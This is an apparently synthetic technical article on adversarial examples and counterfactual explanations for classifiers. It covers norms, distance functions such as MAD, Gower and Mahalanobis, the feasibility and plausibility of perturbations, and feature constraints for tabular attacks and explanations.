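# Realistic constraints on adversarial and counterfactual perturbations: feasibility, plausibility and distance functions for tabular, image, audio and text data

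## Why the smallest change that flips a model's decision can be unrealistic

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank's classifier takes a loan application and returns "grant" or "refuse", while a post office's takes a picture of a handwritten digit and returns the digit. Both receive their input as a list of numbers called features, such as the applicant's age or salary, or the brightness of one dot in the picture. A training procedure fits the decision rule to thousands of past cases. The resulting model returns an answer for any list of numbers of the right length, including lists that describe no possible applicant and pictures of nothing.

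Two fields of research probe such models by altering an input until the answer changes. One studies adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that the model gets them wrong even though their correct label stays the same. The other produces counterfactual explanations, which explain a decision to a person by showing them a changed input that would have received a different one. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives an example of each for the same refused borrower. The counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned 5,000 euros more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. In the adversarial example, she gets the loan by entering two more pets than she has.

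Research on adversarial and counterfactual perturbations looks for small changes, but the smallest change is often unrealistic. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) examined a one-bedroom, 679-square-foot Manhattan flat that a model had valued below $1 million. They used DiCE, a popular generator of counterfactual explanations, to find changes that would raise the valuation above $1 million. One answer increased the flat's area to 1,750 square feet but kept one bedroom and one bathroom. Across four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's answers broke rules that the original records satisfied. The problem starts with how both fields define their task.

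### Measuring a change

A perturbation, δ = x' − x, is the difference between the changed input x' and the original input x. Finding the smallest one requires a measure of size, called a norm. Four norms are common. If a perturbation adds 3 to one feature, subtracts 4 from another and leaves the rest alone, its L0 norm is 2, the number of changed features. Its L1 norm is 7, the sum of the absolute changes. Its L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of 9 + 16, or 5. Its L-infinity norm is 4, the largest absolute change.

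L0 and L1 favour changes to a few features, which makes an explanation easier to read. L-infinity allows small changes to every feature, which suits attacks on photographs because thousands of tiny changes are harder to see than one large one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) states that proposals for generating counterfactuals differ mainly in how they define closeness, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that this choice significantly affects the results. Many methods for tables also weight the features, so that a year of age and a euro of salary do not count equally.

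### One search problem

Write f(x) for the class that the model returns and d(x, x') for the distance between the two inputs. The problem is then:

minimise d(x, x') over all x', subject to f(x') ≠ f(x)

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, use essentially this formulation for both fields. In practice, many programs solve a softened version by minimising miss(x') + λ·d(x, x'), where "miss" measures how far the model's output still is from the desired one and λ sets how heavily distance counts. They start from the original input and repeatedly adjust the features in the direction that lowers the sum fastest. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, described an adversarial perturbation in that paper as "a counterfactual by a different name".

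This problem does not require x' to be something that could exist. The obvious fix is to add a set of permitted inputs. The version in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) requires x' to belong to P, the set of believable inputs, and δ to belong to F, the set of changes the person concerned can make. Much of the research on realism is about how to choose P and F, or how to redesign d so that unrealistic inputs count as far away. Removing candidates can never bring the nearest remaining one closer, and if the permitted set is too small, there may be none left.

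### The linear case

The reason the smallest change can be unrealistic is easiest to see in a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total. This score is w·x + b, and the boundary between the two classes is the set of points where it equals 0.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To reach the boundary it must cancel the present score exactly, so w·δ = −(w·x + b). Now the size of w·δ can never exceed ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with both lengths in L2), and it attains that limit only when δ points along w or directly against it. The shortest perturbation therefore runs along w, and its formula is

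δ = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖²

Any further step in the same direction, however small, crosses the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases a well-known attack on this step. If the boundary is curved, the attack replaces the model with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the class changes.

The formula uses only the weights, the constant and the input. The training data shaped w, but the formula contains no training records, feature averages or correlations between features. Once w is fixed, the step is therefore the same whether it leads to a region with many real cases or one with none. Other norms also ignore the data. Under L1, the smallest change falls entirely on the feature with the largest weight, and under L-infinity, every feature with a nonzero weight moves by the same amount.

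Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers hanging side by side, so they are nearly always equal in the records, and a model accepts an input when x₁ is at least 6. Here w = (1, 0) and b = −6. The input (5, 5) has a score of −1, so the formula gives δ = (1, 0) and the nearest accepted point is (6, 5). No record resembles this point, because two thermometers in the same place do not differ by a whole degree. The point (6, 6) does resemble the records, but its L2 distance from the input is 1.41 instead of 1, and it is also farther away under L0 and L1. Under L-infinity the two points are equally far away, so that distance doesn't favor the realistic point either.

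Training could have produced different weights. The following three models give the same answer on every pair of equal readings, so a test on such data could not distinguish them.

| The model accepts when | Nearest accepted point to (5, 5) | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 12 | (6, 6) | 1.41 |
| x₁ ≥ 6 | (6, 5) | 1.00 |
| 8x₁ − 6x₂ ≥ 12 | (5.16, 4.88) | 0.20 |

The model x₁ + x₂ ≥ 12 yields a realistic answer only because its weights happen to point in the direction in which the data vary. With 8x₁ − 6x₂ ≥ 12, a discrepancy of about a quarter of a degree between the readings is enough for a five-degree room to pass as a six-degree one, which is a simple case of an adversarial example. If the permitted set P contains only equal readings, all three models give (6, 6). This answer is realistic, but we can no longer tell from it that one of the models is fragile.

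### Where real data lie

In the thermometer example, the records lie along a line inside a plane. That line is a simple case of a data manifold, the small part of the space of possible inputs that real data lie near. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features, and picking their values at random almost always produces static, so images of digits occupy only a small part of that space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed et al., 2023) reports that flat subspaces with far fewer dimensions keep most of the information in two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs).

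Training determines where the boundary runs among the data, but constrains it much less elsewhere. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a boundary can separate two classes well where it crosses the data manifold but tilt outside it, passing very close to the data. The boundary of the model 8x₁ − 6x₂ ≥ 12 tilts in this way. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) makes the same argument using images with only two features, against the widespread view that adversarial examples arise because tiny changes add up across very many input features.

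Experiments support this. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on artificial data shaped like circles, in spaces with 1 to 500 surplus dimensions, and attacked them with a single step computed from the model's gradient. Nearly all the perturbations pointed within 20 degrees of a direction perpendicular to the manifold. For real images, nobody knows the manifold exactly. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) estimates it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to a few numbers and rebuilds it, and splits an attack on a picture of an 8 into two parts. The part that left the manifold was large and hard to interpret, while the part that stayed on it was small and made visual sense, blackening pieces of the strokes and beginning to open the loops, as if to turn the 8 into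 a 2. The reliability of this split depends on how well the autoencoder has captured what digits look like.

Not everyone accepts that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Freiesleben reviews competing explanations, including one that attributes adversarial examples to patterns in real data that predict the label well but that people do not use, and argues that the dangerous cases are often realistic inputs that were missing from the model's training data. The linear derivation does not depend on which explanation is correct. It shows that the search does not take the manifold into account, so whether the result lies on it depends on the model's weights.

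### Whether the two are the same thing

An attacker usually wants the change to go unnoticed and needs the correct label to stay the same. For example, every driver must still recognize an altered stop sign as a stop sign. A borrower who was refused a loan needs to notice the change, understand it and perhaps carry it out, and the correct label may well change as a result. Someone who earns more and has paid off a loan may really have become a better risk, so the bank's new decision may be correct.

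Freiesleben builds formal definitions on this difference. An adversarial example is an input within a chosen distance of the original that the model assigns to a different and incorrect class, judged against a true label that human experts usually supply. A counterfactual is the closest input, or one of several equally close, that the model assigns to a different class, whether or not that class is correct. Freiesleben argues that the two concepts are distinct by imagining a perfect classifier. For a picture of a 3, there is a nearest picture that this classifier labels a 9, and that picture really is a 9. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

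He argues that closeness matters less than misclassification in an attack, but that it does matter in an explanation. Suppose an alternative is slightly farther away than the true counterfactual, and differs from it only in that the applicant's gender also changes from female to male. That change doesn't affect the model's output, but the applicant would think it did. Attackers don't have this reason to keep the change as small as possible, and some deliberately go well past the decision boundary because the result is then more likely to fool other models too.

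Browne and Swift had taken the opposite view, that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what their features mean to people. Income can figure in an explanation, for example, but the redness of one pixel cannot. They also reject the reasons Wachter and colleagues had given for the difference, which were unsuitable distance functions and images from outside the space of real ones. They object that changing a single pixel is as sparse as a change can be, yet it can fool a network without explaining anything, and that printed adversarial pictures fool cameras, so such images can exist in the real world. Both objections are good, but the borrower's invented pets are an attack made entirely of meaningful features, so meaning cannot be the whole difference either. Freiesleben's criterion also has a gap, because it is hardest to apply where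 people most want explanations. When a bank's model decides who gets credit, to use material from Browne and Swift, there is no independent truth against which to call the decision wrong.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the outputs of counterfactual and adversarial algorithms. Their version of the Wachter method minimises (f(x') − s)² + λ‖δ‖², where f now stands for the model's score and s for a target score. For a linear model, the solution is δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²), with m = s − f(x). When s = 0, this approaches the DeepFool step derived above as λ shrinks towards 0. The Carlini and Wagner attack moves the input by c·w, where c is a constant, and gives the same step when c = m/‖w‖². For nonlinear models, the result holds only for a local linear approximation. The paper also compares a counterfactual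 method with an adversarial attack that, like it, searches through a generative model, which is trained to produce new samples resembling its training data. Their objectives coincide if they use the same generator and the counterfactual method has no protected features to keep unchanged.

In tests on census and bail records, Pawelczyk and colleagues checked whether the methods ranked the features alike by how much they changed them. The average rank correlation (1 means identical order) was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the Wachter method against the two gradient attacks, between 0.90 and 1.00 for the two generator-based methods, and between 0.57 and 0.86 for mixed pairs. The rankings depended more on how a method searched than on whether it was meant to attack or explain. The set-up contributed to this result, however, because it used plain L2 distance instead of the weighted distance that Wachter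 and colleagues had proposed, and it left every feature free to change. These choices removed most of what ordinarily makes an explanation sensible, so the result is best read as applying to counterfactual search without realism constraints.

With images, the search for a counterfactual explanation can turn into an adversarial attack even more easily. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the search may find an image that is close to the original and changes the class, but alters nothing a person would recognise as a reason. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use this overlap by saving half-finished counterfactuals and training the model to resist them as adversarial examples.

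### Words for realism

"Realistic" can mean feasible, plausible, actionable or imperceptible, and a change can meet one of these demands without meeting another. An input is feasible if it obeys every hard rule about which inputs can exist or come about. A nine-year-old who has held the same job for twelve years is not feasible. An input is more plausible the more it resembles inputs that occur in practice. A one-bedroom flat of 1,750 square feet could be built, but it is implausible because few buyers will have seen one. A change is actionable if it alters only what the person concerned can change, in a direction open to them. If a 50-year-old borrower is told that she would have got the loan at 35, the change describes an ordinary applicant but is not actionable, because she cannot become younger. A change is imperceptible if people do not notice it under stated conditions, as when every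 pixel of a photograph on an ordinary screen brightens by one step in 256.

The line between feasibility and plausibility is partly a choice. Asael and colleagues make the proportions of flats a hard rule, requiring a property with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of its type to be at least as large. This rule forbids the stretched Manhattan flat, which would otherwise only be unlikely. Papers also use the terms differently. Karimi and colleagues reserve "feasible" for what a person can do and "plausible" for what is believable, while *FCx* (2026) aims for "feasible" explanations by combining causal rules with closeness to dense regions of the data.

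The word "valid" needs the most care because researchers use it in different senses. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) follows the usual practice in counterfactual research and calls an input valid if it changes the model's output as desired. By that standard (6, 5) is valid, though "successful" would be a clearer word. Asael and colleagues call a counterfactual invalid when it breaks a rule of the data, even if it flips the decision. In research on adversarial images and text, "valid" often means that people would still give the changed input its original label. If a picture of a 3 is redrawn into a proper 9 and the model calls it a 9, the change is valid in the usual counterfactual sense but a failure in this one.

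## Distance functions for tabular data

Every distance function for tabular data weights the features, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. The weights determine how much a one-unit change in one feature counts relative to a one-unit change in another. Different weights can change which altered input is nearest to the original, and a refused applicant then gets different advice.

### Five law students

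*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* shows how much the choice of distance function matters. In its example, a small neural network predicts students' average grades in their first year of law school from their race, earlier grade average and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). The predictions are on a scale where 0 is the average, and the data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black. For five students, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0.

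They first used the unscaled squared L2 distance, Σ(x'ₖ − xₖ)². The nearest counterfactuals gave one student a race of 0.3 and another −0.4. To prevent this, they ran the search twice per student, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. The race values were now valid, but the grade averages included −1.6 and 8.4. The table gives the results with race fixed, for this distance and two others. Every counterfactual in it has race 0, so both black students become white.

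| Original race, grades, LSAT | Unscaled squared L2: grades, LSAT | Scaled squared L2: grades, LSAT | L1 divided by MAD: grades, LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 0, 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 1, 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 1, 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 0, 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

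A linear model helps explain the strange grades. If the distance is Σaₖδₖ², the shortest successful change moves each feature in proportion to wₖ/aₖ, its weight in the model divided by its weight in the distance. Without scaling, every aₖ is 1, so each feature moves in proportion to its model weight. One grade point is a much larger step than one LSAT point, so a model usually gives it more weight, and the grades then move further. In all five unscaled answers, the grade average moves between two and three times as far as the test score.

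Wachter and colleagues next divided each squared change by the standard deviation of its column, which brought the grades back into range. (The usual divisor is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With the formula as printed, the answer still depends on the units.) Their third distance, the one they recommend as a first choice, leaves the grades exactly as they were and changes only the test score and, for the black students, race. It is an L1 distance in which each change is divided by the column's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

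d(x, x') = Σ |x'ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

As with plain L1, the smallest change in a linear model falls on a single feature, but now it is the feature with the largest |wₖ|·MADₖ. Here that was evidently the LSAT. This makes the result easy to explain. The first student would have had an average prediction with an LSAT score of 34. But the unchanged grades don't show that grades have no effect on the network's prediction, since the other two distances gave counterfactuals in which the grades change.

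### Typical spread and rare values

The MAD of a column is the median of the absolute differences between its values and their median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3, the differences are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and the MAD is 1. The standard deviation is 39 because of the single extreme value, so dividing by it instead of the MAD would make the measured distance for any change to this column 39 times smaller.

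Because the median absolute deviation (MAD) resists extreme values, it is 0 when more than half of a column has the same value, and the formula then divides by zero. Russell (2019) points out in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* that this affects every yes-or-no column. Race in the law-school data is one such column, and the original paper does not explain what weight it used instead. Russell substitutes the standard deviation, multiplied by a constant that makes it comparable with the MAD. For normally distributed data, that constant is about 0.67 (Russell's paper prints 1.48, which converts the MAD to the standard deviation).

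Any scaling by spread assigns a larger distance to switching categories when one of them is rare. Only 6% of the law-school records are of black students, so the standard deviation of the race column is about 0.24. With the 0.67 conversion, switching race counts as about the same distance as moving a numerical feature by six MADs, compared with about three in an evenly divided column. Russell notes that this can make discrimination harder to detect. The original method revealed the network's racial bias only in explanations given to black students, and with a slightly weaker bias it might never have done so, because changing the LSAT score would always have given a closer counterfactual. So although a counterfactual that changes race proves that the decision depends on race, one that leaves race unchanged does not rule this out.

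Russell's remedy is to produce several explanations in turn, each without reusing changes from earlier ones. The first student was white, and a logistic regression model rated them above average. The method found that any one of three changes would move the rating below average: an LSAT score of 33.9, a grade average of 2.5, or being black. The third makes the bias obvious, although the distance function still ranks it last.

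Numerical codes for missing data also distort distances. In a credit dataset released by the scoring company FICO, the column for months since the last missed payment also uses −7 for "condition not met", −8 for no usable records and −9 for no record at the credit bureau. Any distance based on subtraction treats a change from −7 to −8 like a change from 7 months to 8. Russell therefore splits such a column into a number and a set of yes-or-no indicators, and gives a change in each indicator its own weight in the distance.

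### Counting changes and mixing column types

L0 counts only how many features change, which keeps explanations short and avoids the question of units. However, it assigns the same distance to an increase of one dollar and an increase of a million. In Russell's credit explanations for one refused applicant, the fifth in order of weighted L1 distance changes only the average time that the applicant's accounts have been on file, from 78 months to 298. L0 would rank it first, ahead of explanations that change two or three features, even though the change would take more than 18 years if the applicant kept the same accounts.

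For tables that mix numbers with categories, a common choice is the distance that the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971. In its basic form it is an average over the n columns:

d(x, x') = (1/n) Σ dₖ

For a numerical column, dₖ is the absolute change divided by the column's range. For a categorical column, it is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. Every term therefore lies between 0 and 1, whatever the column's units. Suppose an applicant's income rises by 10,000 euros in a dataset where incomes have a range of 100,000 euros, the job category changes, and a third column stays the same. The distance is then (0.1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.37.

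Gower distance has two weaknesses. It divides each numeric difference by the feature's range, so if one applicant's income stretches the range from 100,000 to 2 million, the distance for a raise of 10,000 falls from 0.1 to 0.005. Any change of category also counts as much as moving a number across its whole range, whether the applicant switches from one clerical job to another or from clerk to surgeon.

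### Percentile shifts

Another way to remove units is to measure each change by how many people it overtakes. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define the maximum percentile shift as

cost = maxₖ |Qₖ(x'ₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

where Qₖ(v) is the share of the population whose value for feature k is at most v, and the maximum runs over the features a person can change. If the smallest successful change costs 0.25, nobody in that applicant's position can get the loan without moving at least one feature by 25 percentiles. This makes the measure useful for auditing a model across a whole population.

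In one audit, Ustun and colleagues trained credit models on 30,000 records with increasingly strong penalties on the size of the weights. Test error barely changed, but the median cost among people who could still change the decision rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people no longer had any way to get approved. In another audit, they trained one model on all age groups and a second without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

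The figures assume that a gain of ten percentiles is equally hard in every feature, although an expert can supply other weights. Because the measure takes the maximum, moving one feature by 20 percentiles counts the same as moving ten features by 20 each. The percentile also stops rising at the highest recorded value, so a grade average of 8.4 would count as no harder to reach than the highest one on record. The measure therefore needs separate limits on possible values, which Ustun and colleagues impose.

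They also propose a logarithmic version, Σ log[(1 − Qₖ(x'ₖ)) / (1 − Qₖ(xₖ))], intended to make upward moves harder near the top. As printed, it gives upward moves a negative distance. The move from the 90th percentile to the 95th, for example, comes to log(0.05/0.10), or −0.69. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi, 2022) takes absolute values and adds a matching term for the lower tail. With these changes, the distance is 0.75 from the 90th percentile to the 95th and from the 10th to the 5th, but 0.20 from the 50th to the 55th.

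### Correlated features

All the distances so far assess each column separately and then combine the results. They cannot register that two thermometers hanging side by side ought to agree. The Mahalanobis distance can, because it divides a change by how much the data vary in the direction of that change:

d(x, x') = √[(x' − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x' − x)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair of columns. For two columns with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the squared distance is (δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

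In the room where both thermometers read 5, the model accepts an input when x₁ is at least 6. If the correlation is 0.98, the denominator is 1 − 0.9604 = 0.0396. Moving to (6, 5) gives δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, so the squared distance is 1/0.0396 and the distance is about 5.03. The nearest accepted point is (6, 5.98), at a distance of exactly 1, because δ₂ = 0.98 minimizes the expression when δ₁ = 1. In L2, (6, 5) is closer, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.40 for (6, 5.98).

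For any linear model, the smallest Mahalanobis change is

δ = −(w·x + b) Σw / (wᵀΣw)

This formula has Σw where the L2 formula has w, so the direction of the step now depends on the data as well as the model's weights. For the fragile model that accepts when 8x₁ − 6x₂ is at least 12, the L2-nearest point was (5.16, 4.88), where the readings move apart. The Mahalanobis-nearest point is (5.72, 5.62), at a distance of 0.82, and both readings rise almost together. But the L2-nearest point is only 1.40 away in Mahalanobis distance, because at a correlation of 0.98 the two readings often differ by a quarter of a degree, so an attacker with a slightly larger allowance could still use it.

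The Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix, Σ, to describe linear relationships across the whole table, which may be misleading if the data form separate groups or follow a curve. If a table codes a category as a full set of yes-or-no columns, those columns always add up to 1, so Σ has no inverse and the formula fails unless one drops a column or adjusts the matrix. The distance also measures only the change itself, so it can be small even when an unusual record remains just as unusual.

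Salazar and colleagues combine the Mahalanobis distance with user-chosen weights, minimising ‖W^½ Σ^−½ (x − x')‖. A very large weight on age would keep age fixed if there were no covariance term. Because the covariance term makes the weights apply to mixtures of correlated features, a large weight in the position for age doesn't guarantee that age stays the same. A feature that must stay fixed therefore needs a separate constraint.

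### Deriving the distance from the data

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, arrive at a similar distance by asking what kind of thing a counterfactual is. The usual search treats it as a point scattered around the original record, with no connection to the population the record came from. They treat the original and the counterfactual as two correlated draws from that population. If the data follow a normal distribution with mean μ, and the strength of the correlation is α, the search should look for points that are close, in Mahalanobis distance, to

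(1 − α)μ + αx

This target lies on the line between the average record (α = 0) and the original record x (α = 1). For α below 1, the measure is not strictly a distance from x, because x does not minimize it unless x is the average record.

Williams and colleagues put this measure into four existing counterfactual generators and tested each on four datasets. For each counterfactual, they calculated the share of the five nearest recorded cases that had the desired label. This share rose in all 16 combinations, while the L2 distance from the original rose in 15. Some gains were small in practical terms. With the Wachter method on census data, the share rose from 6% to 12%, so most neighbours still had the wrong label.

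On home-equity loan data, the new measure raised the number of features that the Wachter method changed unnecessarily from 1.8 to 6.9. These features could go back to their original values without affecting the decision. Records in this dataset vary far more in some directions than in others, and the main direction of variation is of little use to the classifier. Williams and colleagues explain that the search then has to move along the minor directions, which involve many features at once. Such a change may look natural as a whole but give a borrower a poor idea of what mattered to the decision. In their survey, no method was the favourite on every dataset.

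### Costs in money

Attackers can measure a change more directly, by its cost and utility. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that imperceptibility, the usual requirement for attacks on images, has no clear meaning in a table. Their example is a fraud detector that receives a payment's amount and the type of phone that sent it. Nobody can say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is perceptible. Perceptibility also matters little, since a fraudster who gets a payment past the detector by changing it from $200 to $2,000 has still succeeded.

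Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a cost c(x, x'), the money an attacker must spend to change x into x', and allow any change within a budget. Unlike an ordinary distance, this cost can differ between raising a feature and lowering it. They also drop the requirement that the correct label stay the same, because an evasion the attacker can afford harms the defender whether or not the label changes. In their experiments, they add up a separate cost for each changed feature.

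A second version subtracts this cost from the attacker's gain. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ from a case worth g will spend at most g − τ. They will therefore spend more on a $2,000 fraud than on a $200 one, and a defence that assumes the same budget for every case will underprotect the valuable ones.

To find attacks, Kireev and colleagues changed one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moved the model's score furthest per unit of cost. On records of about 600,000 card transactions, the average successful attack earned between roughly $10 and $125, depending on the model. They then tested adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples. It worked while attackers stayed within the budget the defender had assumed, but attackers with a budget of 1,000 made large profits against a model trained for a budget of 10. On home-loan data, training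 against a fixed budget sometimes increased the earnings of attackers who chose their targets by profit.

Attackers can look up what they pay to change each feature, but defenders have to estimate it. Underestimating the prices doesn't weaken security, since a model that resists attacks at low prices also resists them at higher ones, but it may reduce accuracy. Adding up the prices feature by feature also assumes that each change is paid for separately, when one expense can change several features. For example, heating a room raises the readings on two thermometers for one fuel bill. Causal models of cost address this problem.

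### What a benchmark of attacks found

It would matter little which measure of size an attack minimised if the measures usually agreed. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on whether they do, from five attacks, eleven datasets and four models (logistic regression, a basic neural network and two transformers designed for tables). Three of the datasets mixed numerical and categorical columns, and the rest were purely numerical.

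Three of the attacks keep the change to every feature within a fixed L-infinity limit. FGSM takes one step that moves each feature by the full limit in the direction that increases the model's error. BIM takes several smaller steps. PGD does the same from a random starting point near the original. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, look for a change with a small L2 norm. Random noise served as a baseline.

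He and colleagues scored the results on four measures of subtlety:

- Proximity is the L2 distance from the original.
- Sparsity is the L0 distance.
- Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance and counts a result as an outlier if it exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. For two features and a 5% significance level, the threshold is about 2.45, so the move from (5, 5) to (6, 5) would count as an outlier and the move to (6, 5.98) would not.
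- Sensitivity divides each change by the column's standard deviation, so that changes to features with little natural variation count for more.

The L-infinity attacks fooled the models more reliably than the L2 attacks but moved records further from the data. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, every example the L-infinity attacks produced was an outlier, compared with 22% to 51% for DeepFool and 6% to 9% for Carlini and Wagner, both L2 attacks. On census records, the L2 distances were 0.30 to 0.41 for DeepFool and mostly between 0.64 and 1.96 for the L-infinity attacks, with PGD reaching 4.42. Carlini and Wagner had the smallest distances, but some were zero because the attack had changed nothing. A small L2 norm also did not guarantee a plausible result. On a breast-cancer dataset, at least two thirds of the results were outliers for every attack.

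Some of this trade-off follows from how L2 distance is calculated. With a limit of 0.3 and eleven features, an FGSM step can have an L2 length of up to 0.3 × √11, or 0.99. On white-wine data, which has eleven features, FGSM's average distance against logistic regression was 0.89. An attack that changes every feature by the full limit will have a large L2 distance even if a smaller step would have worked. The attack's settings also mattered. BIM's success against one transformer fell as its limit grew, until He and colleagues used more, smaller steps.

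The attacks also handled categorical columns poorly. Against the three neural models on the mixed datasets, all the attacks except PGD changed mainly the numbers and left the categories almost untouched. PGD changed about half of the yes-or-no columns that encode categories. Because it treats these columns as ordinary numbers, it does not ensure that exactly one category stays switched on, which is the same fractional race problem as before. He and colleagues suggest Gower distance as a better basis for future attacks.

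### Whether one distance can do everything

He and colleagues also combined their four measures into a single score and concluded that DeepFool offered the best balance between success and subtlety. They used a harmonic mean, in which the smallest value has the most influence. Lower values are better on all four measures, so one excellent result can hide three poor ones. For example, the harmonic mean of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 is about 0.04. The ranking of the attacks may stay the same with a different average, but the score is weak evidence that an attack is subtle in every respect.

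Similarity, effort and detectability can rank the same inputs differently, so no single distance function is right for all three. Someone who warms one thermometer in their hand produces (6, 5). This is the most similar accepted input by L2 and takes almost no effort, but anyone who compares the two readings will notice it. Heating the room produces roughly (6, 6), which is less similar by L2 and uses fuel, but the readings look normal.

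Attackers can use money as a common unit. Kireev and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of detection and subtracting the expected loss from the gain. A refused borrower has no such unit for weighing a longer explanation against a harder change or a less typical profile. One can still minimise one quantity and cap another, for example by finding the easiest change whose Mahalanobis distance stays below 2.45. That limit excludes (6, 5), even if warming a thermometer by hand is easy.

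## Rules that the records in a table must obey

A distance function can assign a large distance to an impossible record, but it can't exclude it. If every other record that changes the model's decision is even farther away, the search will still return the one with an impossible grade average of 8.4. A rule excludes that record whatever its distance. But someone has to write the rules, and the search has to find a record that satisfies all of them and still changes the decision.

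### Kinds of rule

Some columns, such as a patient's blood group or an applicant's date of birth, must stay as they are, so a program leaves them out of the search. Type rules specify whether a column holds a whole number, a decimal or a category. Many neural networks receive a category in one-hot form, with a separate column for each option. If there are three kinds of job, (0, 1, 0) stands for the second. Every entry must be 0 or 1 and exactly one must be 1, so neither (0.5, 0.5, 0) nor (1, 1, 0) represents a job. Range rules set the lowest and highest allowed values, such as 0 and 120 for age.

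Relations connect several columns, and they cause most of the trouble. The hostname in a web address can't be longer than the whole address. In records of network traffic, only connections that use the TCP protocol can have TCP flags. In loan records from the company Lending Club, the monthly instalment I follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months n:

I = L·R(1 + R)ⁿ / ((1 + R)ⁿ − 1)

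A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has an instalment of $332.14. If a search raises the amount to $11,000 and changes nothing else, the resulting record describes an impossible loan. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) identified ten relations in the loan data and 360 in CTU-13, a collection of legitimate and malicious network traffic.

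Database researchers often write relations as denial constraints, which name a combination that may not occur:

not (P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₘ)

Each P compares a column with a fixed value or with the same column in another record. "Not (age below 17 and education = doctorate)" applies to one record at a time, but other denial constraints apply to pairs of records. For example, two taxpayers in the same state who both have children, or both have none, must have the same child exemption. To check a new record against this rule, a program has to compare it with every stored record, so in a table of 100,000 taxpayers the rule becomes 100,000 conditions.

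Some of these rules restrict how a record may change, though most apply to a single record. For example, "widowed" and "never married" are both valid values for marital status, but a widowed person cannot become never married. Asael and colleagues assign this change an infinite distance in one of their tests.

Researchers enforce simple rules more often than relations between columns. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on tabular models. Of these, 38 enforced types and ranges, 33 kept some columns fixed, and 28 dealt with relations. Only 13 did all three. Another 13, some of them also counted in these groups, stated no relations for at least part of their method and relied on a model, usually a generative one, to learn them from the data. The review cites a test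 in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

At each step, PGD and similar attacks alter a record only to increase the model's error. They don't keep a loan's amount and instalment in proportion, so the first step usually breaks the formula that links the two. When Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD on neural networks, it changed the decision for 22% of rejected loan applications and for all the malicious traffic, but none of the altered records obeyed all the rules.

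Trying to correct the records afterwards with a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, also had a success rate of zero. On the traffic data, the solver found a legal version of every record, but the model classified all of them correctly again. On the loan data, the solver found a legal record within the distance limit in only 2.4% of cases.

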